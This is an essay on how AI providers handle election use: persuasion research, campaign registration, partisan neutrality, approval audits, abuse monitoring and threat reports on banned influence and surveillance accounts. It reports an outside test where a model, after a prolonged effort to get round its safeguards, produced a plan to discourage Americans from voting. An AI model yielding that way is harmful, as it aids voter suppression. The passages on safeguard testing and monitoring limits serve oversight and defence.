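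Participants in experiments are paid to talk with a chatbot, but most voters have no reason to do so. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*. In survey experiments with 10,417 people, they found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign ads once people were exposed to them. They also simulated the cost of reaching voters and estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods, though the ordinary methods were much easier to scale up.

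The effect also fades. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, roughly 40 percent of it was left after a month. If 1 percent of a state's 4 million voters talked to a candidate's chatbot a month before the election, that would be 40,000 people. If half of them already supported her and the conversation persuaded 3 percent of the rest to change their vote, 600 people would switch. If 40 percent of the effect lasted, 240 of them would still be persuaded on election day.

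20,000 × 0.03 × 0.4 = 240 votes

Each switched vote changes the margin by two, so she gains 480 votes on her opponent. If the bot reached ten times as many people, she would gain 4,800, or about 0.12 percent of the votes cast. That would decide only a very close race, and her opponent might have a chatbot too. The figure of three in a hundred is invented, because a few points on a scale of support don't translate directly into votes.

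Studies of real campaigns give another reason for caution. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) analysed 49 field experiments on canvassing, phone calls, mail and similar methods. Its best estimate of their average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. One exception was campaigns that worked unusually hard to identify persuadable voters. That work is expensive when people do it, but AI may make it cheap. The experiments predate chatbots, so they can't rule out a larger effect from a long conversation with one.

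The risk is probably greatest in contests that voters know least about. Lin and colleagues found large effects on Massachusetts residents' support for a ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. Voters also rely on AI more in such contests. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most people who asked Claude about the election wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures. More than 5 percent of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were specifically about elections or voting. A bot that argued for one side of an obscure measure could reach voters with few settled opinions.

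All these experiments used models that are now well behind the best available. Newer models may be more persuasive, though Hackenburg and colleagues found that training and instructions mattered more than model size. The evidence gives providers a fair reason to be careful with campaign chatbots, particularly in minor contests, but much less reason to stop campaigns from writing their emails with AI.

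### How well the companies apply their rules

A ban protects nobody if the model still produces the banned material. In August 2023, The Washington Post asked ChatGPT for a message urging suburban women in their forties to vote for Trump and another urging young city dwellers to vote for Biden. ChatGPT wrote both, although OpenAI's policy already barred campaign material aimed at particular demographic groups.

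OpenAI enforced its rule more visibly in January 2024. A start-up called Delphi had built Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated Representative Dean Phillips, for a super PAC supporting his presidential bid. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums but must operate independently of the candidate.) The news item *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action* cites a Washington Post report that Delphi could no longer use OpenAI's platform. The super PAC reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model.

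A list of registered campaigns might have helped little in this case, because OpenAI's customer was a software company whose client, a super PAC, was legally separate from the candidate. OpenAI could act because its rule covered the bot regardless of who had ordered it. But the ban did not stop the super PAC from looking for a model that nobody could switch off.

Anthropic has published more about how its models behave. *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports how they responded to 600 prompts. The models were supposed to refuse the harmful half, such as requests for election misinformation, and help with the legitimate half, such as requests for campaign content or civic resources. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 percent of the time, which is about one mistake in 600. Including legitimate requests was sensible, because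 otherwise a model that refused everything would have had a perfect score.

The models did slightly worse in longer simulated conversations that followed the tactics of influence operations, with Sonnet 4.6 responding appropriately 90 percent of the time and Opus 4.7 94 percent. Anthropic wrote and scored these tests itself. *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an outside test in October in which the older Opus 4.6 produced a plan to discourage Americans from voting after a prolonged attempt to get round its safeguards.

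OpenAI couldn't learn from either kind of test whether its campaign rule works. A single email asking a voter to support a candidate is ordinary writing, but it breaks the rule when it is part of a bulk mailing. A model that processes one request at a time may not be able to detect this. To enforce a limit on scale, the provider has to count requests across an account, and perhaps across several accounts. Anthropic's rules have a similar gap, because the model can't check whether the campaign deletes the AI disclosure before sending the email.

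Violations seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.002 percent of them, or roughly five, involved requests that broke its election rules. After the vote, Anthropic reported that misuse had remained rare. But the analysis seems to have focused on the consumer app, whereas a campaign that wanted 50,000 emails would probably use the API. The count also excludes any violations that Anthropic did not recognise.

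### What registering campaigns would add

A provider could ask every campaign to register before using its models, in addition to following the usage policy. Registration would help the provider interpret account activity. If an account suddenly generates thousands of similar messages about a Senate race, the customer might be a campaign, a spammer or a political scientist running an experiment. A reviewer who knows it is a campaign can call its office and ask about the messages without suspending the account first.

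Registering campaign accounts would also help with impersonation. Anthropic bans content that falsely appears to come from a candidate, but enforcing the ban requires knowing who speaks for the candidate. A registered account would give the provider a contact who could confirm whether a message was genuine. The provider could also warn that contact if a hacker seemed to have taken over the campaign's account.

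Registration would mostly miss the people who cause the most concern. A group that hides its identity won't register, and a volunteer with a personal account may never think of herself as a campaign. Facebook's experience with political advertisers suggests how hard it is to find those who don't register. *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) examined 33.8 million ads and found that Facebook missed 61 percent more political ads than it detected worldwide, and that 55 percent of the ads it flagged as political in the United States were not political. An AI provider would have a harder job, because it sees drafts, which may never reach a voter, and often can't see what the customer finally sends.

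Even honest campaigns are hard to verify. A US Senate campaign has a committee number from the Federal Election Commission, but anyone can copy that public number into a form, so the provider would have to send a code to the address or treasurer in the official filing. A candidate for a town council has no federal number, and someone still deciding whether to run may not have registered with anyone. The United States has roughly half a million elected offices, each with its own filing rules, and the provider would need a procedure for other countries too.

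The burden falls mainly on small and new campaigns. A Senate campaign has a compliance lawyer who can complete the form in a morning. A first-time candidate with $2,000 and a day job has to do it herself, perhaps without a separate bank account or an office address to show. Delay can hurt her more than the paperwork. A British general election takes place 25 working days after Parliament is dissolved, so a check that lasts a week uses up a fifth of the campaign. An incumbent could have registered years earlier, and established parties could register all their candidates at once.

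Registration also creates a sensitive record, because opponents and foreign intelligence services would be interested in a list of the campaigns that use a model and the names of their staff and consultants. The provider would have to protect the record, limit which employees could see it and delete it after the election. If the provider only needed to know that a customer was a campaign, it could keep the result of the check and discard the supporting documents.

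For memos, speeches, ordinary correspondence or a few hundred leaflets for a town council race, the drawbacks of heightened screening outweigh its small benefit. It is better for a provider to apply the same use rules to everyone, so that a business, a union or a rich supporter can't do for a candidate what the candidate's own campaign isn't allowed to do.

The case for screening is stronger when a customer wants to run a public political chatbot or send advocacy in very large volumes. Both reach many voters, and the evidence of persuasion is strongest for chatbots. The provider could require these customers to register before giving them access, as it does for restricted cybersecurity tools, whether they are campaigns, super PACs, unions or consultants. They would state who is paying, which candidate or measure they support and how they will disclose the use of AI. OpenAI could require registration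 through its existing exceptions, and Anthropic could add it to what its policy already permits.

Such a scheme needs a threshold that a small campaign won't cross by accident. If the provider set it at 10,000 advocacy messages a month, a school board candidate writing to 600 supporters would not have to register, but a Senate campaign would have to register before sending 50,000 emails. A consultant could split the work among five accounts to stay under the limit, so the provider would have to add up the traffic of accounts with the same owner or payment card. The provider should also set a deadline, perhaps three working days, after which the customer gets temporary access if nobody has reviewed the application. Otherwise, a backlog in October would leave late entrants without access when they needed to reach voters.

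## Treating rival parties and candidates alike

A provider that makes campaigns register before they run a chatbot will eventually approve a Democrat and refuse a Republican, or the reverse. The rejected campaign will suspect favouritism. To answer that suspicion, the provider has to show that it is neutral, meaning that it applies the same rules in the same way to rival parties and candidates.

Neutrality covers three duties. Equal access means rival campaigns can buy the same models at the same price and on the same conditions. Equal enforcement means the provider responds the same way when rival campaigns break the same rule. Even-handed answers mean the model treats rival campaigns' views with equal care. A provider can meet one duty and fail another, for instance by selling to both parties but suspending only one when both break its rule on bulk emails.

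### No general duty to serve every party

A common carrier is a business, such as a railway or telephone company, that must serve the whole public without unjust discrimination. Brookings' *AI makes the fight for net neutrality even more important* traces this duty in US telecommunications to an 1860 law that required the transcontinental telegraph to transmit messages impartially, in the order it received them. No US court appears to have held that AI providers are common carriers, but if they were, they could not turn away a party they disliked.

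In the closest case, the Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google in 2022, alleging that Gmail had sent its emails to users' spam folders for a short period each month. The trial judge dismissed the case. According to MediaPost's *Policy Group Backs Google In Battle With RNC Over Spam Filters*, he ruled that email providers are not common carriers in California and that the state's civil rights law does not cover discrimination by political affiliation. In *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal, largely because the RNC sent email to Gmail users but did not use Gmail itself.

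A campaign that an AI provider turned away would be in a better position, because it would have tried to buy the service. It would still have to persuade a court that a California law on businesses that carry "persons, property, or messages" applies to a company whose model writes the message. The Ninth Circuit doubted that the carrier law applied even to email, but its ruling is not binding precedent, and the court did not decide whether the civil rights law protects political affiliation.

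A few cities prohibit political discrimination by businesses that serve the public. Washington, D.C., protects political affiliation, and Seattle has a similar rule for political ideology. It is less clear whether such laws protect campaign committees or only individuals, and how far they apply to companies that sell online from another state.

Radio and television stations face much stricter rules. Under the federal Communications Act, a station that lets one candidate use its airtime must offer rivals for the same office an equal opportunity, with exceptions for news coverage. Commercial stations must also give candidates for federal office reasonable access, and they may not censor what a candidate says in that time. Congress justified these duties on the grounds that stations hold licences to use the public airwaves. AI providers hold no such licence, and these rules do not apply to them.

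Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, want Congress or the states to bar AI providers from unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality of service. They are concerned about start-ups that depend on a provider and also compete with it. They describe how Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf in 2025 after reports that OpenAI might buy it. A broadly worded ban might protect campaigns too, but nobody has enacted one.

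The European Union's Digital Markets Act goes further for other kinds of platform, banning discriminatory access on the largest ones. Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the European Commission recently decided not to extend the act to generative AI services. Even if it did cover them, a rejected political party might have trouble using it, because the act protects businesses that rely on a platform.

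For most American campaigns, equal access to AI is good practice rather than a legal right. A provider could voluntarily adopt the broadcasters' rule. If it lets one Senate candidate run a public chatbot, it could tell the other candidates in that race that they may apply on the same terms. This would help challengers most, since they are less likely to know they can apply.

### Why price and terms matter

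Federal election law does not require a provider to sell to every campaign, but it restricts what the provider may charge. Corporations may not contribute to federal candidates or parties, in money or in kind. The Federal Election Commission's *Advisory Opinion 2018-11* (2018) explains that in-kind contributions include any service sold for less than the "usual and normal charge", meaning the going commercial rate. If a provider bills a Senate campaign $20,000 for $50,000 worth of API access as a favour, it has probably made an illegal contribution of $30,000.

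Discounts are legal if they have a business reason. The FEC let AT&T charge political committees a lower rate for handling donations by text message because the rate reflected the expected volume, payment size and call-centre work. But in 1996 the FEC decided that CompuServe could not give a committee a free electronic bulletin board in return for goodwill. An AI provider can therefore give a campaign the same volume discount as a retailer with the same traffic, but it can't waive the bill to win the candidate's goodwill.

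Terms matter as well as price. A company avoids making a contribution if it offers a campaign the terms available to "all similarly situated persons in the general public". A provider that gave one candidate early use of an unreleased model would have a weak case that it had made no contribution, even if it charged the list price, because no other customer could get the same deal.

In 2018 Microsoft asked the US Federal Election Commission (FEC) whether it could give campaigns free account security through a programme called AccountGuard. The package included training, and warnings when a foreign state had attacked an account, according to the FEC's summary, *AO 2018-11* (2018). The commission approved it partly because Microsoft would offer it on a nonpartisan basis to all its election-sensitive customers, including nonprofit organisations and vendors. The commission also reasoned that a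 hacked campaign could damage Microsoft's brand and that the company would learn about threats to its other customers.

The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog on money in politics, had objected in *CLC comment on AO 2018-11* (2018) that by the same logic a security firm could give candidates free bodyguards, because an attack on a client would hurt the firm's reputation. It added that a free service meant to win market share is still a contribution. The objection has some force, since a company can describe almost any gift to a politician as protection for its brand. Under the nonpartisan condition, a free service is open to everyone and can't easily be a reward for one candidate, but it can still earn the company goodwill in both parties.

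An AI provider could rely on similar reasoning to warn every registered campaign about hacked accounts or fake messages in a candidate's name. Free credits for writing speeches would be harder to defend, because the provider would be giving away the product it sells. The 2018 opinion protects only activity that matches Microsoft's in every material respect, so a provider with a different plan should ask the FEC for its own opinion. States set their own limits for state and local races.

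A provider still doesn't have to approve every campaign. In a later case, *MUR 7991* (2023), the FEC repeated that a vendor need not serve committees "representing all political ideologies" and may set objective business criteria. A provider can refuse a committee that won't say who is paying, as long as it would refuse the other party's committees for the same reason.

### The Gmail complaint

Two campaigns with identical contracts can still get different treatment if the provider's filters act against one more often. The 2023 case concerned a complaint of this kind from Republican committees, which said Gmail's spam filter amounted to an illegal contribution to Joe Biden and other Democrats.

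They relied on an experiment at North Carolina State University, where computer scientists set up 102 email accounts in 2020 and subscribed them to the mailing lists of Biden, Donald Trump and 234 candidates for Congress. In accounts that the researchers left alone for five months, Gmail marked 67.6 percent of Republican emails and 8.2 percent of Democratic ones as spam. Microsoft's Outlook marked a larger share of Democratic emails as spam, 95.8 percent compared with 75.4 percent of Republican ones.

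Users could change the result. When the researchers moved every message out of Gmail's spam folder, the filter adjusted, and the share it marked as spam fell to about 5 percent for Republican emails and zero for Democratic emails.

The FEC dismissed the complaint because the unequal rates did not establish a political purpose. It was willing to assume that the experiment was sound, but the ban covers only services that a company provides to influence an election. Google had credibly explained that its filter existed to keep users safe and happy, and the researchers themselves saw no reason to think that the bias was deliberate.

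Nobody has settled why the rates differed. Google said the researchers had ignored factors such as whether a sender had authenticated its emails and how other users had marked them. Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC’s Lawsuit Over Gmail’s Spam Filter*, suggests that Republican emails may have looked more like spam. The RNC alleged that the diversions stopped once it sued, although it was then sending even more email. The courts dismissed its case early, so neither account was tested at trial.

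Under the FEC's reasoning, an AI provider could use a classifier that suspends twice as many Republican accounts as Democratic ones without breaking federal election law, provided that it built the classifier for ordinary commercial reasons. One side could still lose a lot. *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026) reports on a study by two university researchers of periods in 2025 when several email services treated Republican fundraising appeals as spam. One period ended when Google dropped a widely used blacklist that had wrongly flagged the emails. The $117 million estimate depends on a guess about what donors would otherwise have given, but a provider that buys a filter from someone else should take the risk of similar errors seriously.

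Google has since changed its system. *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that since September, any political committee registered with a federal, state or local election authority has been able to apply to become a verified sender. A nonprofit called Campaign Verify checks each applicant's identity and background. A verified committee's emails then go to inboxes unless users mark more than 0.3 percent of them as spam over 14 days, a limit that is the same for every committee.

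AI providers could have an outside body check campaigns' identities, which would take one politically sensitive decision away from their staff. They could also set numerical limits, which would leave less room for judgement than a rule against "abusive" messaging. For campaign chatbots, a provider could test a sample of answers every week and warn the campaign when more than a stated share gave false information about voting. It would have to use the same questions, threshold and number of warnings for both parties.

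### Even-handed answers

No general US law requires a private company's chatbot to be politically balanced, but the federal government sets conditions for the models it buys. In July 2025 the president ordered agencies not to buy models with "ideological biases or social agendas", and the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance that December. According to Crowell & Moring, a draft clause from the General Services Administration (GSA) in June 2026 turned these conditions into "unbiased AI principles" for contractors. It would require models to be truthful, put historical accuracy first, acknowledge uncertainty and not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas". GSA's March draft had given diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of such a dogma, but the June draft removed it.

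The June draft also gave suppliers some protection against arbitrary decisions. An agency had to explain in writing what was wrong and let the supplier fix it before ending the contract for cause and charging the supplier for removing the system. But officials who work for a president of one party decide whether a model is unbiased, and a supplier could satisfy them with a model that the other party considers slanted. The principles apply to what contractors supply to agencies, so they give campaigns no right to balanced answers.

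Anthropic tests its models for even-handedness before each launch. It gives them prompts that express views from across the political spectrum and scores how consistently and impartially they respond. A model that defended one position at length and gave the opposing one a single sentence would score badly. In April 2026 Anthropic reported scores of 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, though it has released newer models since. The company published its method and data so that others could repeat the test, and at the time it was working with three outside organisations on a broader review.

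A single score doesn't show which side a model's errors hurt. A model that mishandles five out of 100 pairs of opposing prompts would score 95 percent. If three of the errors hurt the left and two hurt the right, they may be noise, but if all five hurt the same side, the model is probably biased. The score also measures equal treatment more than accuracy, so a model could score well by being equally generous to two false claims.

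Anthropic adds instructions on political neutrality to every conversation on Claude.ai, its consumer app. A campaign that builds its own software on the API writes its own instructions, so the model may behave differently in that software.

Campaigns also need one-sided speeches, and a balance test isn't designed to measure how well a model writes them. For these customers, neutrality means that the model writes equally good speeches for both sides. To test this, the provider could ask for a speech on housing for a Democrat and another for a Republican, and have experienced speechwriters from both parties rate them. It should also count refusals and unrequested warnings. If a model adds a caveat to every Republican speech on immigration and to no Democratic one, the Republican gets a worse product for the same price.

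### AI companies' own political spending

Campaigns have more reason to doubt a provider's neutrality when the people who run it are paying to defeat them. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms. Much of it went to two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules, and Public First wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

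OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to the super PAC Leading the Future. They dropped plans to give another $25 million, and Brockman told staff he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the group had become (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). OpenAI had already said that no outside political group speaks for it. Some of its employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance.

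Brockman has also given to a plainly partisan group. *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026), an article in the trade publication Everything-PR News, reports that his $25 million made him the largest donor in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. According to PaidForPolitics' *Who funds MAGA INC.?*, the group spent $44.1 million on the 2026 congressional races, all of it to support Republicans or oppose Democrats.

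*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in federal records that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First network. The company gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit linked to the network, and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says that both gifts were for public education and policy work and that nobody may use them to influence a candidate's election. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the recipient as a group that was backing candidates for Congress. Both descriptions can be true, but money for policy work can free other donations for elections, so the restriction may do little to reassure a candidate whom the network opposes.

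The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written a state AI safety law and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

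Suppose both men had wanted to run a public chatbot that spring. If OpenAI had refused Bores, he would have known that its president had helped fund the attacks on him, and if Anthropic had refused Lasher, he would have known that its chief executive had given to the network behind his opponent. Either candidate would have found it hard to believe that the refusal was honest, even if it was. None of these reports alleges that either company treated a campaign unfairly.

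Since 2010, US companies have been legally free to give unlimited sums to groups that spend independently of candidates. A company may give $10 million to a super PAC that supports a candidate, but it may not give the candidate a $10,000 discount. The independence requirement is a particular risk for AI providers because they may hold a campaign's unpublished drafts. If an executive shared the contents with a super PAC that supports the campaign, the super PAC's spending could become an illegal contribution.

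A provider's simplest option is to stop funding groups that take part in elections and to ask its senior executives to do the same, though it can't easily control what they do with their own money. If it doesn't do this, it can list its own and its executives' donations on the page where campaigns apply. It can also bar anyone who has donated to a group active in a race from accessing that race's applications and account data. If the donor is the company's president, this won't be enough, because every reviewer knows whom the president supports. Campaigns should then be able to appeal to someone outside the company.

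### Auditing approvals

A provider can check its own decisions by comparing approval rates across parties. Suppose 200 campaigns from each of two parties apply to run chatbots. The provider approves 180 from Party A, or 90 percent, and 164 from Party B, or 82 percent. Some gap would appear by luck even if the reviewers were fair, so an auditor divides the actual gap by the gap that luck would typically produce to get a number called z.

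z = (0.90 − 0.82) / √(0.86 × 0.14 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 2.3

The 0.86 is the approval rate for all 400 applicants, and 0.14 is the refusal rate. If the reviewers treated the parties alike, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about once in 50 audits. That is a good reason to examine the files, though it doesn't show what the auditor will find in them.

Now suppose that only 40 campaigns from each party apply, and the provider approves 36 from one and 33 from the other. The gap is almost the same, at 7.5 points, but z is only about 1. Fair reviewers would produce a gap at least this large about one time in three, so it doesn't prove bias. But with so few applicants, even a serious bias could go unnoticed. For a minor party with three applicants, the only useful audit is to read all three files.

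An auditor who makes enough comparisons will also find a gap that is due to chance. With ten comparisons, such as by state, office or month, there is roughly a 40 percent chance that at least one will have a z above 2 even if nobody is biased. The provider should therefore decide in advance which comparison it will use to test for bias, and treat the others as leads to investigate.

### When the parties behave differently

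Approval rates can differ without bias. In the example with 200 applicants from each party, perhaps 20 campaigns from Party A and 36 from Party B would not say who was paying for the chatbot. If the reviewers refused all of those and approved everyone else, they applied one rule to both parties, and the gap reflects what the applicants did. Google made a similar argument about senders who had not authenticated their emails.

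Equal approval rates can also hide bias. Suppose the provider approves 180 of 200 campaigns from each party, but 30 applicants from Party A had concealed who was paying, compared with 5 from Party B. The reviewers must have approved at least 10 campaigns from Party A that broke the disclosure rule and refused at least 15 from Party B that followed it. An auditor who looked only at the totals would miss both errors.

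The auditor therefore has to compare campaigns that did the same thing. Among campaigns that disclosed who was paying, for example, the auditor would check whether both parties were approved equally often and waited equally long. Waiting times need a separate check because an approval that arrives in November is in effect a refusal, since it comes too late to help the campaign.

A rule can also be unfair even when the provider applies it correctly. If one party's campaigns mostly buy through a shared consultant, a rule against shared accounts will hit that party harder. The provider should ask whether the rule prevents enough harm to justify the difference, and whether separate accounts under the same consultant would prevent that harm just as well.

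Blind review can prevent some bias. A colleague removes the candidate's name, the party and the slogans, and the reviewer sees only who is paying, what the chatbot will do and how it will disclose that it is an AI. This works poorly when the application includes sample messages, because most reviewers could quickly guess which party wants to repeal a gun law. In those cases the provider can have two reviewers with different political views decide separately and send disagreements to a third.

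The provider can also test its reviewers with invented applications, as Findley and his colleagues did with banks. It writes 100 applications and sends each one to two different reviewers, once for each party. It then looks only at the pairs that got different results. If there are 12 such pairs and Party B does worse in 10 of them, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4 percent of the time. Differences in the parties' behaviour can't explain the split, since the two versions are identical except for the party.

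Written reasons let an auditor compare all the refusals under one rule and see whether "unclear funding" meant a missing form for one party and a hidden donor for the other. Reasons that mention a candidate's opinions would reveal a problem at once, as Coutts' papers on Nigel Farage did.

To compare how a provider treats rival parties, somebody has to record which party each applicant belongs to. The provider can take that from public election filings and give it only to the auditor, so that reviewers never see a list sorted by party. The auditor should preferably come from outside the company and publish the totals after each election, including the number of suspensions and how long each party's campaigns waited for an answer.

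## Checking how approved customers use the model

An audit of approvals can't show what customers did once they had access. A campaign may change consultants in September, and a border police unit that answered every question honestly in March may get a new commander in June. The provider has to keep checking, but how much it can check depends on the account.

### What a provider can observe

Monitoring usually starts with classifiers that flag possible banned uses. When an account collects enough flags, a reviewer can read its conversations if the company stored them. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse. The logs can include the customer's prompts, the model's responses and the classifiers' results.

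A single conversation often looks harmless, so investigators also examine whole accounts and the links between them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account that rewrote news stories with a political slant. Investigators connected it to about 70 websites that posed as independent local newsrooms but shared hosting. A reviewer who saw only one of the network's 8,913 articles might have taken it for ordinary journalism, but on one day in September 2025 the sites had published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. Anthropic traced the network to a French advertising agency that apparently changed its politics to suit each client.

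AI companies also learn of abuse from outsiders. Anthropic found seven of the nine influence operations in that report through its own investigations. It learned of another through a tip from a project that tracks Russia's Wagner mercenary group, and of the ninth through a tip from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), in turn, credits Anthropic's reporting with helping it link two operations to the same actor. Antitrust law might prevent AI companies from sharing lists of rejected customers, but it hasn't stopped these exchanges.

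Cloud companies can help check customers who buy through them, since they know who pays and how heavily each customer uses the service. Anthropic said in *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) that it was working with Amazon and Google to detect election-related misuse on their platforms, and that it was auditing how customers of its direct API used the model.

In an audit, someone compares what the customer does with what the contract allows. An attestation is weaker, because the customer only signs a statement that it has followed the terms. The head of the border police unit might sign one every six months, confirming that staff used the model only on people already under investigation. The signature proves little, but it gives a named official a reason to check whether the statement is true. An attestation also takes little effort, and the provider can ask for one even where it can't see how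 the customer uses the model.

### Where the provider loses sight

A provider that grants an ordinary government office zero data retention can lose most of its ability to see how the office uses the model. OpenAI then excludes the customer's content from its abuse logs and makes the customer responsible for its users' behaviour. Software still checks each request, but OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. For example, one request to summarise a woman's public posts is unremarkable, but any reviewer would worry about five hundred such requests if they all concerned people who attended the same protest. If the provider kept none of those requests, nobody could connect them afterwards.

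A ministry that must store its data in its own country may be harder to monitor, even if it never wanted secrecy. OpenAI lets API customers store their data in countries such as Japan, India and the United Kingdom, but customers who do so must use either zero retention or a similar setting that also keeps their content out of the abuse logs.

In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping data from its most capable models, even for customers with zero retention and those who came through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It deletes the data after 30 days unless its software has flagged it or the law requires otherwise. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did not follow, and in August it previewed a system that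 searches for patterns across requests without showing OpenAI staff the content. Anthropic announced its own version in September and gave eligible customers zero retention on its Fable models until the new system was ready.

| Arrangement | Who holds the content | Who looks into an alert |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's standard API | OpenAI, usually for up to 30 days | OpenAI's staff |
| Zero data retention alone | Only the customer, if it keeps a copy | OpenAI, without the content |
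| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI in a form that only the customer can decrypt | The customer, while OpenAI sees the type and severity of the alert |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, in its own cloud account if it chooses | The customer's staff |

The new systems suit a bank worried about a hacker with a stolen password, because the bank wants to know about the misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the software looks for stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, among other serious misuse. It doesn't mention surveillance. If a minister has ordered the misuse, an alert to the ministry goes to the people responsible.

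OpenAI's system is better in this respect because the company learns that something is wrong and can act. But an alert marked "surveillance, high severity" wouldn't show whether a court had approved the work, and the ministry decides whether to share the content. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a customer to investigate a severe risk. It gives the customer written notice first, which is fair to an honest agency but would also warn one that is misusing the model.

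Anthropic's June rule would have done little about surveillance. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that every surveillance case in the company's threat report involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, not the stronger Fable or Mythos models. A provider that keeps records only for its strongest models will miss a police force that uses an ordinary one to compile dossiers. To catch this, the provider would have to choose which records to keep partly based on who the customer is.

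The provider also sees less of how customers use the model when they buy access through a reseller, and nothing once they download the weights. On a classified network, there may be logs that the provider's staff aren't allowed to read.

### What the threat reports show

OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports about accounts they have banned. These reports are the best public evidence of how states and political operators misuse commercial models.

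In the most serious surveillance case, Anthropic found that a single subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Mali's capital, had used Claude to engineer a national surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The system monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks and can produce a dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had the warrant check removed from the part that writes the dossiers. Anthropic doesn't explain how it found the account. Banning the account ended the consultant's design work with Claude, but the system ran on local computers with other models, so the intelligence service could keep using it.

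Anthropic's internal detection uncovered a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. A technology company in Istanbul sold access to the platform, which was disguised as a defence against disinformation. It used census and electoral data to target voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, managed about a thousand fake accounts on X and produced false allegations against an opposition politician. One request was for a million artificial views for the sitting prime minister's account. The operators also sought a contract with the national communications regulator, apparently without success.

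Anthropic rated the Malaysian operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an influence operation spreads. The material appeared on several platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence that it had reached genuine communities.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Other reports the user pasted in described a much larger effort against critics of the Chinese government, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models running locally.

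OpenAI doesn't say what first drew its attention to the account, but its investigators used details from the reports to find matching posts online. The campaign against Takaichi had hardly any audience. No video on one YouTube channel had more than four views, and the most popular image on the art site Pixiv had 108.

Some operations reach many more people. Anthropic put a Russian operation in the Central African Republic in Category Four because a local radio station broadcast its material every day. In October 2026 OpenAI gave a Russian operation in Latin America a Category 5 rating, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it.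 Local employees who seem not to have known who employed them produced much of what the operation's fake research centre published, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). Much of this account's activity might have looked like office work to a classifier.

A provider can't judge an operation's reach from the generated text either. In another Russian case, OpenAI matched six posts on X to a single batch of ChatGPT output. One post had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while another had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

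The Breakout Scale doesn't measure the harm from surveillance, which can be severe without any audience. The 25 million SIM cards in Mali show how many people the system can watch, but not how many the government has detained because of it. Anthropic's report supports the fear that cheap AI labour will remove a limit on state power. A Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups once had many teams of analysts, but now a single office uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month.

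### Would screening have exposed them?

None of the users in Mali, Malaysia and China appears to have signed up as a government or campaign customer, so a tier for declared government customers would have missed all of them. The Malian system came from one person's subscription, and the Malaysian platform was a private company's product.

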